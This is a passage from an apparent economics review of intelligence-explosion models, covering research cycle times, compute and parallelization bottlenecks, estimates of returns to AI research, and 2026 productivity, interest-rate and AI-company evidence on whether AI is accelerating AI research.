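That route comes from the time it takes to go round the loop. In a differential equation, each improvement instantly helps to produce the next. In practice, a better training method helps with research only after someone has trained a model with it, and Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. Starting from A = 1, the equation dA/dt = A² reaches infinity after one unit of time. If A instead rises by A² once at the end of each unit, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. A still grows extremely fast, but it is finite after any finite number of steps.

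A singularity requires infinitely many cycles to fit into a finite time, so the time per cycle must approach zero quickly. This happens in an early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which computers double in speed after two years. The researchers running on them then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. If the cycles instead shrank to a half, a third, a quarter of the original length and so on, their total would grow without limit and there would be no singularity.

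Ord proves that a singularity occurs in this setting only if the cycle times add up to a finite total and A grows without bound. Larger gains per cycle can't make up for cycles that shrink too slowly. But if the cycles shrink fast enough, adding the same small amount to A each time produces a singularity.

He thinks cycle times are very unlikely to approach zero. Some loops are short, such as rewriting the software around a fixed model, but they improve only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, and their gains would soon run out. He finds it plausible that growth in an intelligence explosion would accelerate while automation shortened the cycle, settle at a much faster exponential rate once the cycle could get no shorter, and finally level off as AI approached some limit.

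Li and colleagues reach a similar result by another method. They keep the idea production function but let new software join the research workforce only after a fixed delay. Any delay removes the singularity for every value of r, but growth is still double-exponential if r is above 1. With a three-month delay and r at about 1.4, the logarithm of A eventually doubles every 6.4 months, so a hundredfold improvement would become ten-thousandfold in about half a year and a hundred-millionfold about half a year after that.

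The threshold for acceleration is therefore still r = 1, but the date in the simple model no longer corresponds to any event. For most practical purposes, the condition matters more than the date. A constant tenfold speed-up, with no acceleration, would deliver a decade of progress every year, and Ord regards even that as dangerous.

Ord's analysis also limits what can be concluded from measurements taken along the way. If some index of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, a reader of the earlier models might infer hyperbolic growth. But if that pattern continued, the index would rise about 310-fold in a year and never reach infinity. Whether a singularity lies ahead depends on the whole future path of returns and cycle times, so returns measured over a limited range are evidence but can't settle the question. Ord suggests that governments might require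 AI companies to report how long their cycles take.

Even telling acceleration from steady growth could take a long time. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an ideal observer would need to see if they knew the starting rate and exactly what kind of acceleration to look for. For an r of about 1.4 and an error rate of 5%, their formula gives roughly 130 improvements if each raises A by 1%, at which point about 60% of the expected time to the singularity remains. If each improvement doubles A, eight or nine are enough, but only about a tenth of the time remains. A real observer would know far less and so might detect the acceleration even later, especially if progress arrives in a few large steps.

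### Whether a million researchers can work at once

Ord's argument concerns how long a research cycle takes, but there may also be a limit on how much research fits into one. Trammell argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that the usual models wrongly set no such limit. In these models, a λ below 1 allows for duplicated work, but extra researchers always help. At λ = 0.5, a trillion times as many researchers would still make progress a million times as fast. Trammell, now head of economics at Epoch AI, finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test several rounds of improvements.

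He therefore caps effective research effort at the level "parallelization technology" allows. This is anything that helps people or machines divide up research, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. It could include a simulator accurate enough to test many changes to the factory at once, or software that coordinates teams of AI agents doing AI research.

The outcome depends on how fast this ceiling rises. In the notation used here, let each doubling of A raise the ceiling by m doublings. If m is 1 or more, the ceiling keeps pace with the AI workforce and the condition is still r above 1. If m is lower, the ceiling eventually binds, research effort grows only as fast as A^m, and acceleration requires

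m · r > 1

When r is 2, an m of 0.8 gives a slower explosion, an m of 0.5 gives steady exponential growth, and a lower m makes growth fade. Trammell describes three corresponding cases: the usual result, a delayed explosion, and a higher growth rate that doesn't keep rising. An r above 1 is no longer enough to predict a software explosion, though an r below 1 would still be good evidence against one.

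Hardly anyone has studied how quickly the ceiling rises. Some steps in training runs and experiments must wait for earlier ones, and this sequence takes less time on faster chips but not on a larger number of chips. Coordination may be easier for machines than for people, since every copy of a model starts with the same knowledge and can read the others' results without years of education. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump, after which the ceiling could limit progress again. The copies' similarity is also a drawback, and he suspects that a hundred Einsteins would have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

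He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Fixing the period separates the effect of crowding from the effect of ideas getting harder to find, which are barely distinguishable in the historical data. He still thinks automated research will probably cause a technological explosion. Besides adding more researchers, AI could speed up research by getting better at choosing what to investigate.

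### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

In most of these models, better software means more artificial researchers, each about as good as before. Ord says this describes an explosion of labour more than of intelligence. Unlimited cheap copies of a system might still fail at work where answers are hard to score. Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI objects that, under the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could also outdo the researcher who led development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

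Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much research a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks. Doing a familiar task better therefore counts as efficiency. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, as in the weak-link models. The next table uses Tadepalli's formula to calculate the total research of a company with 1,000 human researchers, in units of one human researcher's work, when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5.

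| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour worth 10,000 researchers | Worth 100,000 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,600 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 90% | 11,000 | 55,000 | 100,000 |
| 99% | 11,000 | 101,000 | 10 million |

Across the top row, AI gets cheaper but learns no new tasks, so the tasks left to humans soon limit research to four times what the people could do alone. Down the column for 10,000 researchers, AI learns more tasks but gets no cheaper. Automating more than 90% of tasks adds nothing there, because the same chips have to cover more work. Research keeps growing only if AI gets cheaper and learns more tasks at the same time, which means moving both right and down in the table.

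For a self-sustaining acceleration, both kinds of progress must therefore outrun the rising difficulty of ideas. If each 1% rise in A makes AI η% (eta) more efficient and shrinks the share of tasks left to humans by μ% (mu), the conditions are

λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

where σ is the elasticity between tasks. With η at 1, the efficiency condition is the familiar r above 1. The capability condition is additional, and it replaces the assumption that AI already does everything. In this model AI never does quite all the research, but an explosion is possible as long as the human share keeps shrinking fast enough. If AI did take over every task, only the efficiency condition would remain.

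To estimate capability progress, Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI can complete about half the time. Combined with the spread of task lengths in METR's test, these measurements imply that each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the work still left to humans. On the central estimates, the left-hand side is 3.45 for the capability condition and 1.07 for the efficiency condition. Both exceed 1 in 49% of simulations with varied inputs, though Tadepalli says this figure is not the probability of an explosion. The efficiency value is the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations.

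That ranking goes against the usual worry about weak links, since it makes the supply of AI labour a likelier obstacle than the tasks AI can't do. The ranking depends on treating length as the only thing that makes a research task hard. METR's 96 tasks come with timed human attempts, and Tadepalli's calculation assumes that a model can do every task up to some length and none beyond it. If even 1% of research were hard for some other reason and could only ever be done by people, the capability condition would fail, and growth would fade as research neared the ceiling set by that 1%.

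The model also counts only the chips that run AI researchers. Companies need chips to train new models and run experiments too, and a shortage for either use could stop the acceleration even if both conditions held.

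## Estimates of the returns to research in AI

Davidson's 2023 simulation used an r of 1.25 for AI software, which he got by halving an estimate from image recognition. Others have since tried to measure r more carefully, usually by comparing the rate of software improvement with the growth rate of research effort. Both rates are hard to observe, because AI companies publish little about their research spending and there is no agreed measure of how good software is.

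### Chess programs and image recognition

Erdil and colleagues' best software data came from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test proposed changes on a shared system. They measured research effort by the number of tests per day, and technology by how much less computing the program needed to play equally well. They estimated an r of 0.83 (standard error 0.15) from 255 observations between 2013 and 2024. The link between effort and progress was statistically significant, unlike in their US productivity data.

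For Stockfish, dividing the growth of efficiency (55% a year) by the growth of testing (23% a year) would have given an r of 2.4 rather than one below 1. This shortcut is accurate only if progress has settled at its steady rate.

The estimates for AI itself use only one average rate of improvement per field, not a yearly series. Each starts from a deliberately vague guess, with a 90% chance that r lies between 0.03 and 37, and narrows it using that single observation. For computer vision, the central estimate is 1.4, with a 90% interval from 0.8 to 2.4. For reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, it is 1.6, with an interval from 0.5 to 3.7.

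The estimate for computer vision is almost the same as the simple ratio. Efficiency doubled every nine months and the number of people publishing in the field doubled about every 13 months, so the ratio is 13/9, or about 1.4. The result therefore depends heavily on who counts as a researcher. Erdil and colleagues counted people who published papers covering both computer vision and deep learning, a young field that grew by about 90% a year from a small base. Davidson's 2023 count of people publishing on computer vision grew by 20% a year. With his count, the same efficiency data would give an r of about 5.

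Daniel Eth and Davidson drew on these estimates in a 2025 report for the research group Forethought, "Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?". They concluded that feedback from automated research could plausibly overcome diminishing returns.

### Language models and OpenAI's budget

Later that year, Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, applied the same method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90% interval for language models ran from 1.07 to 3.21. The other two, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both include values below 1. Research effort again came from publication records. (Ho and Whitfill describe their measure as the number of papers, and Chan and colleagues describe it as the number of distinct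 authors.)

Publications are a poor measure of the work done inside AI companies, so Ho and Whitfill also tried an estimate based on OpenAI's own staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. If software improves at a steady rate, then

r = growth of software efficiency / (c × growth of computing + (1 − c) × growth of staff)

where c is computing's share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget included $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries, which makes c 59%. Adjusting for equity pay and for staff who don't do research raises it to about 75%, and Ho and Whitfill used 67%. Computing grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and software efficiency threefold. In continuous growth rates, the calculation is

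1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.95

This value of r is just below 1, but the threefold figure for software progress is uncertain. Estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues range from 1.5-fold a year, for initial training at small scale, to tenfold, for everything that goes into a model. With the same inputs, tenfold progress gives an r of 2, so the choice of published measure can move r from below 1 to above it.

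### From r to a speed

Chan and colleagues worked out how fast progress would accelerate on the publication-based estimates. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Once AI does all the research, each doubling of software efficiency then takes 2^(1.01 − 1.40), or 76%, as long as the one before. A tenfold increase in the growth rate takes about 8.5 doublings, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current pace. The total is then

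4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The 17-month figure depends on λ and β separately, and the data constrain each of them much less than they constrain their ratio. A λ of 1.40 is also suspicious, because it means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, when duplicated work should make it less than twice as fast. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic. The next table keeps r the same and lowers λ.

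| λ | β | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time to a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1 | 0.72 | 82% | 23 months |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 91% | 44 months |

On the other hand, the calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate jump when the artificial researchers start work. It also does not account for shortages of data and of computing power for experiments.

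### Whether researchers can make up for a shortage of chips

Computing power for experiments may be the most important omission. OpenAI's figures give very different answers depending on how the calculation treats it:

| Treatment of computing power | Number to compare with 1 |
|---|---|
| Ignored, so that staff are the only research input | 1.3 |
| Counted as a research input that keeps growing | 0.95 |
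| Counted, then held fixed while the AI workforce grows | 0.3 |

The last row assumes that research effort is computing^0.67 × labour^0.33. With a fixed stock of chips, doubling the AI workforce raises research effort by only 26%, so r has to exceed 3 for progress to accelerate. Ho and Whitfill point out that this correction would put all their estimates below the threshold.

It also assumes that the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers, σ, is exactly 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ and worked out what each possibility implies when the number of chips is fixed:

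| σ between computing and researchers | Condition for runaway progress |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r × labour's share of research above 1 |
| Below 1 | β below 0 |

If σ is below 1, the supply of chips eventually limits research effort, however many artificial researchers there are. Progress can then keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. If ideas did get easier to find, a constant number of human researchers would also produce runaway progress, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

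They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers. If companies respond to a 1% fall in the relative price of computing by using more than 1% more computing per employee, σ is above 1. The baseline estimate was 2.58, which means researchers can readily make up for a shortage of chips.

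Whitfill and Wu then replaced the amount of research computing with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, because an experiment may be informative only if it is close in size to the largest current models. Their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Although σ cannot be negative in the model, this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

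To see how the same companies can produce both results, suppose each calculation comes to cost a tenth as much, while the largest models need 100 times as many calculations. A near-frontier experiment then costs ten times as much. Suppose also that companies spend a growing share of their research budgets on computing. If research depends on the number of calculations, companies are shifting their spending towards something that has become cheaper, which suggests that it is a good substitute for labour. If research depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, they are shifting it towards something that has become more expensive, which suggests that they can't do without it.

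The dispute over chips is therefore largely about whether small experiments are informative enough. If they are, better algorithms relax the constraint further by reducing the compute each experiment needs. Each doubling of efficiency could then double both the AI workforce and the number of experiments, and the condition would return to r above 1 even with a σ below 1. If experiments have to keep pace with the largest models, better algorithms don't help in this way, because companies also use them to make the largest models more powerful. To change this conclusion, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, since a fixed ability to do so wouldn't be enough.

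The available data can't settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong if it did. The one-third figure is also doubtful, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other development work. Even the baseline result depends on how computing prices are calculated. With a different method, σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line of 1.

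A σ below 1 would still allow a large temporary acceleration. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a σ of 0.83 and finds that unlimited AI labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast. The formula for weak links gives this figure if labour accounts for half of research spending. If labour accounts for a third, as at OpenAI, the limit is about 8 times, and with that same share and a σ of 0.5 it is only 1.5 times.

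### A threshold for today's AI systems

The estimates so far describe a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI systems already help enough for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI capability from better algorithms) > 1

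One estimate measures AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. A unit is roughly the difference between Anthropic's successive models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Across past models, multiplying training compute by 2.7 has raised the index by about 6.5 units. The estimate assumes that better algorithms have the same effect, so a one-unit gain requires algorithms that are about 15% more efficient. It puts the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. That efficiency gain therefore eventually takes about 15% more research effort. Progress sustains its own acceleration if a one-unit gain in capability makes research at least 15% more productive.

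Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per unit of the index. They assume that AI gave engineers little or no help in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Engineers at the company later reported that AI made them four times as productive. The index rose by 16 units in that time, so the gain was about 9% per unit if each unit brought the same percentage gain. They conclude that AI progress is probably not yet accelerating by itself, but that the gain per unit is rising and could soon cross the threshold.

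Both numbers are uncertain. The fourfold figure is the engineers' judgement, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. It also describes people's productivity, although much of the research budget goes to computing. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain for staff raises total effort by only about 3% per unit. But if software efficiency has been growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, the return to research is about 2 and the threshold falls to 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. The gain may also have been faster recently than the average suggests. If all of it came during the last eight units, it was 19% per unit.

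Crossing the threshold might also produce only a spurt. If two steps in training a model each account for half the cost, and AI improves only one of them, the total cost can't fall by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making code run faster on a given chip. Some of these tasks have limited room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. AI's ability to improve algorithms, mathematics and code could also accelerate without a similar acceleration in the wider abilities that raise economic output.

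An experiment by METR offers some evidence of such limits. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, which human programmers had been doing in a public contest. The agents found cheap improvements early on, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% improvement, and their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence about how newer or better-organised agents would do.

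### Which way the errors run

Some flaws in the estimates have a known direction:

| Problem | Likely error in r |
|---|---|
| Software and computing power grew together | Too high |
| Some software gains came from new data that a fixed research budget couldn't supply | Too high |
| Company figures leave out academic research, which grew more slowly | Too low |
| Most estimates leave out improvements made after initial training | Too low |
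| More capable researchers may be worth more than extra researchers | Too low |
| Publication counts cover too narrow or too broad a field | Either |
| Researchers may move into fields because progress there looks easy | Either |
| Estimates measure the cost of training AI, but the cost of running it determines the size of the workforce | Unknown |

The most serious problem for an argument about a fixed stock of chips is that software and computing have grown together. Some algorithms bring large gains only in large training runs. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, greatly improves results at large scale but helps much less at small scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that algorithms for initial training improved 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Using the slower rate would cut an estimate of r by more than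 half.

In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by the available computing power. Software progress would then look rapid as long as companies kept buying chips, and capability would stop rising soon after they stopped. However, researchers may have developed algorithms for large runs because their companies were scaling up. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have reason to look for improvements that don't require larger runs, as many academic researchers already do.

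The problem of measuring capability is harder to correct. A doubling of training efficiency lets a company build a better model with the same chips, but nobody knows how many extra researchers that improvement is worth. The standard calculation treats it as a doubling of the workforce, which is too low if intelligence is especially valuable in research. But progress has plausibly been much slower when measured by intelligence instead of efficiency, which would lower r.

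### Measurements that would narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think that more statistical work on the existing data would add little, and recommend experiments. A company could give similar teams randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much each team improves an algorithm. It could also test whether improvements found in small training runs still work in much larger ones. These experiments would help settle which of Whitfill and Wu's two results is closer to the truth. Another experiment would vary algorithms and training data separately to find out how much past progress came from better data. The main difficulty is cost, because testing an idea at the scale of the largest models takes as much computing as training one of them, which few organisations can afford.

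Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising the number of researchers as well, perhaps using AI agents in place of people to reduce the cost. A cheaper option would be for companies to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Suppose that doubling both would double progress, and that labour accounts for a third of research effort. The gains from doubling each input alone would then add up to 85% if σ is 1, to 70% if σ is 0.5, and to almost nothing if σ is near zero. Managers' guesses could probably rule out a σ near zero, but are unlikely to be precise enough to show whether σ is above or below 1.

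Ordinary company records would be enough to fill other gaps in the evidence. Outsiders have almost no figures for how AI companies divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Reliable estimates of the computing used to train leading models mostly stop in 2024, so recent software progress is also uncertain. With both sets of figures, researchers could recalculate the return to research each year instead of assuming that it is 1. The most useful evidence on the 15% threshold would be a randomised trial that gives researchers AI models of different capability and measures how much more they achieve. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring companies to report such information in a standard form to officials and outside auditors.

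## What output statistics and AI companies' records show so far

If growth theory is right about AI, an acceleration should eventually appear in national statistics on output and productivity, and perhaps earlier in interest rates and in AI companies' records of their own research. By late 2026, the companies' records show a large change, but the national statistics show little out of the ordinary.

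### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus, who shared the 2018 Nobel Prize with Romer, worked out how an approaching acceleration in growth should show up in ordinary economic data. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he uses "singularity" to mean a sharp acceleration rather than infinite output at a finite date. Hanson summarised the model in *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. A typical simulation keeps labour constant, improves information capital (computers and software) by 10% a year, and sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital at 1.25.

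Because the elasticity is above 1, information capital earns a growing share of income as it becomes more abundant. The ratio of its income to labour's grows at (1 − 1/1.25), or one fifth, of the rate at which the effective quantity of information capital grows relative to labour. Suppose that quantity grows by 15% a year, and that computers start with 3% of income, about what they now earn in US private business:

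| Year | Computers' share of income | Contribution to annual output growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 0.5 points |
| 50 | 12% | 1.8 points |
| 100 | 38% | 5.7 points |
| 150 | 74% | 11 points |

In Nordhaus's model, growth accelerates even though innovation never speeds up. A rising capital share and faster productivity growth should therefore appear before explosive growth, probably decades before. He derived six such predictions, and the data moved in the opposite direction for four of them.

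The capital share still gives little support to the model. According to Jones and Tonetti's figures, computers account for a smaller share of business income than they did in 2000. The latest data, from the third quarter of 2026, fit Nordhaus's prediction slightly better. Labour costs per unit of output fell at an annual rate of 0.7% while prices rose, so workers' share of business income almost certainly fell. But one quarter is far too short to establish a trend, and labour's share might fall for many other reasons.

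The tests also assume that the elasticity never changes, whereas the case for explosive growth depends on AI raising it. Data from before such a rise would look much like the data Nordhaus had. His result is therefore good evidence that ordinary computing was not already leading to explosive growth, but much weaker evidence about AI that can replace workers.

### US productivity in late 2026

US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures vary a lot, and the rise over the whole year was 2.1%, according to the title of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

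That matches the average since the end of 2019 calculated by Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported the figure from remarks he made in July. Furman thought AI might have added half a percentage point in total since 2019, or less than a tenth of a point a year. He expected productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%, and rejected the 10% a year that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

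Output per hour also rises when workers get more equipment, so TFP is closer to the A of the growth models. The San Francisco Fed publishes a version of TFP growth that removes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder. It was 0.07% over the year to the first quarter of 2026, when labour productivity grew by about 2.5%, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai that his own calculation of TFP growth for 2026 was negative. TFP growth is noisy over a single year, but these figures show no sign of an acceleration.

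In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper mostly completed in June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also judged that AI's effect on aggregate productivity had been small so far. They thought the recent pickup in productivity probably reflected causes that predate generative AI, but they expected AI to have large and lasting effects later.

AI's main effect on output has so far come through spending. In November, Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate the data-centre boom's effect on GDP (*The AI Boom's Two Engines*, 2026). Spending on data centres and their equipment had reached about 2.5% of US GDP, 1.3 points above its earlier trend. He assumed that three quarters of the extra spending went on imports, which add nothing to US output, so the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The estimate rose to 0.6% when he included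 the rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend.

These are increases in the level of GDP. A 0.3% increase over the roughly two years since the boom began adds less than 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. The figures also exclude any productivity gains from using AI, and Furman called the signs of such gains "debatable and not large". The growth models depend on machines supplying more output, whereas extra demand in an economy already at full employment mostly pushes up interest rates and prices. Private investment outside data centres and related equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

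### The interest-rate test

Asset prices depend on what investors expect, so they could reveal a coming acceleration before it reaches the output statistics. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the price to watch is the long-term real interest rate, the rate after subtracting inflation. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save, and more reason to borrow now. People who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save either. Both expectations push rates up. In the simplest model,

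real rate = impatience + θ × growth of consumption + annual risk of extinction

where θ (theta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If θ is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much.

With certain growth of 30% a year, the formula gives a rate above 30%. Investors who are unsure would demand much less. Suppose impatience is 1%, θ is 1 and there is no risk of extinction. Growth is normally 2%, but in the explosive case it jumps to 30% after ten years and stays there. The rate on a 30-year bond is then:

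| Chance of the explosive case | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.6% |
| Certain | 21.7% |

The bond's payout is almost worthless to people in the explosive case, so a 50% chance of that case halves the bond's price. Over 30 years, this adds only 2.3 percentage points to the annual rate.

Chow and colleagues found that higher real interest rates tended to precede faster GDP growth over the next 10 to 20 years in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, which issue inflation-linked bonds. The periods overlap, so there are fewer independent observations than data points. The researchers found similar results using professional inflation forecasts from 89 countries. In the online post that became the paper, they noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to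 arrive in that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, replies that growth also brings new and better goods, so a dollar could buy more satisfaction in the future than it does now. People would then save more, and rates might fall. Chow and colleagues had included models with new goods among their extensions. Other critics doubt that people who fear extinction would spend their savings, since money keeps its value in the futures where they survive. Fear of long stagnation could also lower rates, hiding the effect of hopes for explosive growth.

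Long-term US real interest rates have stayed in the low single digits since the paper appeared. Under the table's assumptions, this implies that investors are not close to certain of explosive growth within a few decades, but they could give it a 10% or 20% chance without a detectable effect on rates. Davidson's 30% probability for the whole century would hardly affect rates either. A moderate rise would now also be hard to interpret, because in Furman's simulation the data-centre boom raises rates through ordinary demand.

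Share prices are a worse guide. As Chow and colleagues explain, explosive growth would raise both future profits and the interest rate used to discount them, so share prices could rise or fall. Seven companies building AI infrastructure account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's launch in 2022, so investors expect large profits, but not necessarily explosive growth.

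### What AI companies report

Anthropic reports that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Chan and colleagues, who cite the figures, also report that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

How much AI speeds up research depends on more than its share of the work. If AI does 26% of the tasks at the old pace, and people move to the other 74%, research becomes 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If AI can do unlimited amounts of its 26% and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, research becomes about 1.8 times as fast. Both figures are too high if much of AI's work consists of extra experiments and tools that people would not otherwise have bothered with.

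OpenAI reports using AI in practically every part of the company and says that agents that run code help train, evaluate and secure its next models. Google makes a similar statement about its technical work. Neither statement includes a number that could be compared with Anthropic's. Chan and colleagues add that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks, drawn from the company's own research, that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

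The most direct estimate of speed comes from METR, which investigated Anthropic with access to internal information. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that the company's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration and that other inputs, such as computing power, caused the rest.

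From this, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that AI alone speeds up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7, or 2^0.8. Applying the same exponent to the ends of METR's range gives 1.2 and 2.4. Because of the 1.7 estimate, all of the forecasters came to believe that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

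Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, but the evidence covers only about a year of faster progress.

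Other estimates vary widely. In an August forecast, the AI Futures Project cited a METR study in which AI made participants 1.04 to 1.2 times as productive. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff had estimated a fourfold gain in April. An estimate of 1.7 falls between METR's and the staff's figures, and between the 1.35 and 1.8 calculated from the share of automated work, so the records are at least roughly consistent.

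Anthropic has its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Capabilities must be advancing, or the company must expect them to advance, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. In the filing for its share sale, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's report as evidence that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

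A doubled pace does not mean that progress will keep accelerating, because a large one-off increase in research effort speeds up progress temporarily even if r is below 1. In its first year, a temporary speedup can look the same as an explosion, especially while the company keeps adding chips. In September, Cunningham and colleagues still put the gain in research productivity below the 15% threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

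### Fast research in a slow economy

AI research can speed up greatly before output does. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow kind matters for the feedback loop. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency used to add ten points to some measure of broad capability, but now adds only five because AI lacks data on work outside AI research. If efficiency also doubles twice as often, broad capability rises no faster than before.

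Firms also have to use what AI can already do. Carollo and colleagues find that most US firms use it lightly or not at all. Furman says that perhaps 10% of firms have learned to use it well and gained a lot, most have barely started, and some have become less productive because they employ people to work out what to do with it. If firms producing a tenth of output gained 10% in a year, another tenth lost 5% and the rest stayed the same, national productivity would rise by only half a percentage point. Economists call this pattern of early losses and later gains a J-curve. Even after firms adopt AI, Baumol's cost disease can hold down growth as long as some essential tasks still need people.

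Davidson's 2023 simulation leaves out these delays, and it would put full automation of cognitive work more than five years away given today's growth. Anyone who expects full automation before 2030 must therefore think either that the delays are long, so that companies are using far less AI than would be profitable, or that the last steps will come much faster than in the simulation.

### Telling a delay from a failure

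The theory predicts explosive growth only once machines can replace people in nearly all work, so ordinary growth in 2026 does not refute it. For the same reason, the companies' records do not confirm it. But proponents could explain away slow growth indefinitely by appealing to delays, unless they say in advance what would count against them. Some measurements would help:

| What to measure | Sign of a delay | Sign of a failure |
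|---|---|---|
| Productivity of firms that use AI heavily | Keeps pulling away from other firms | Rises once, then grows at the usual rate |
| Share of business income earned by AI and chips | Rises as AI gets cheaper and better | Falls, as computers' share has since 2000 |
| AI's ability at work that is hard to check | Improves along with its coding | Falls further behind |
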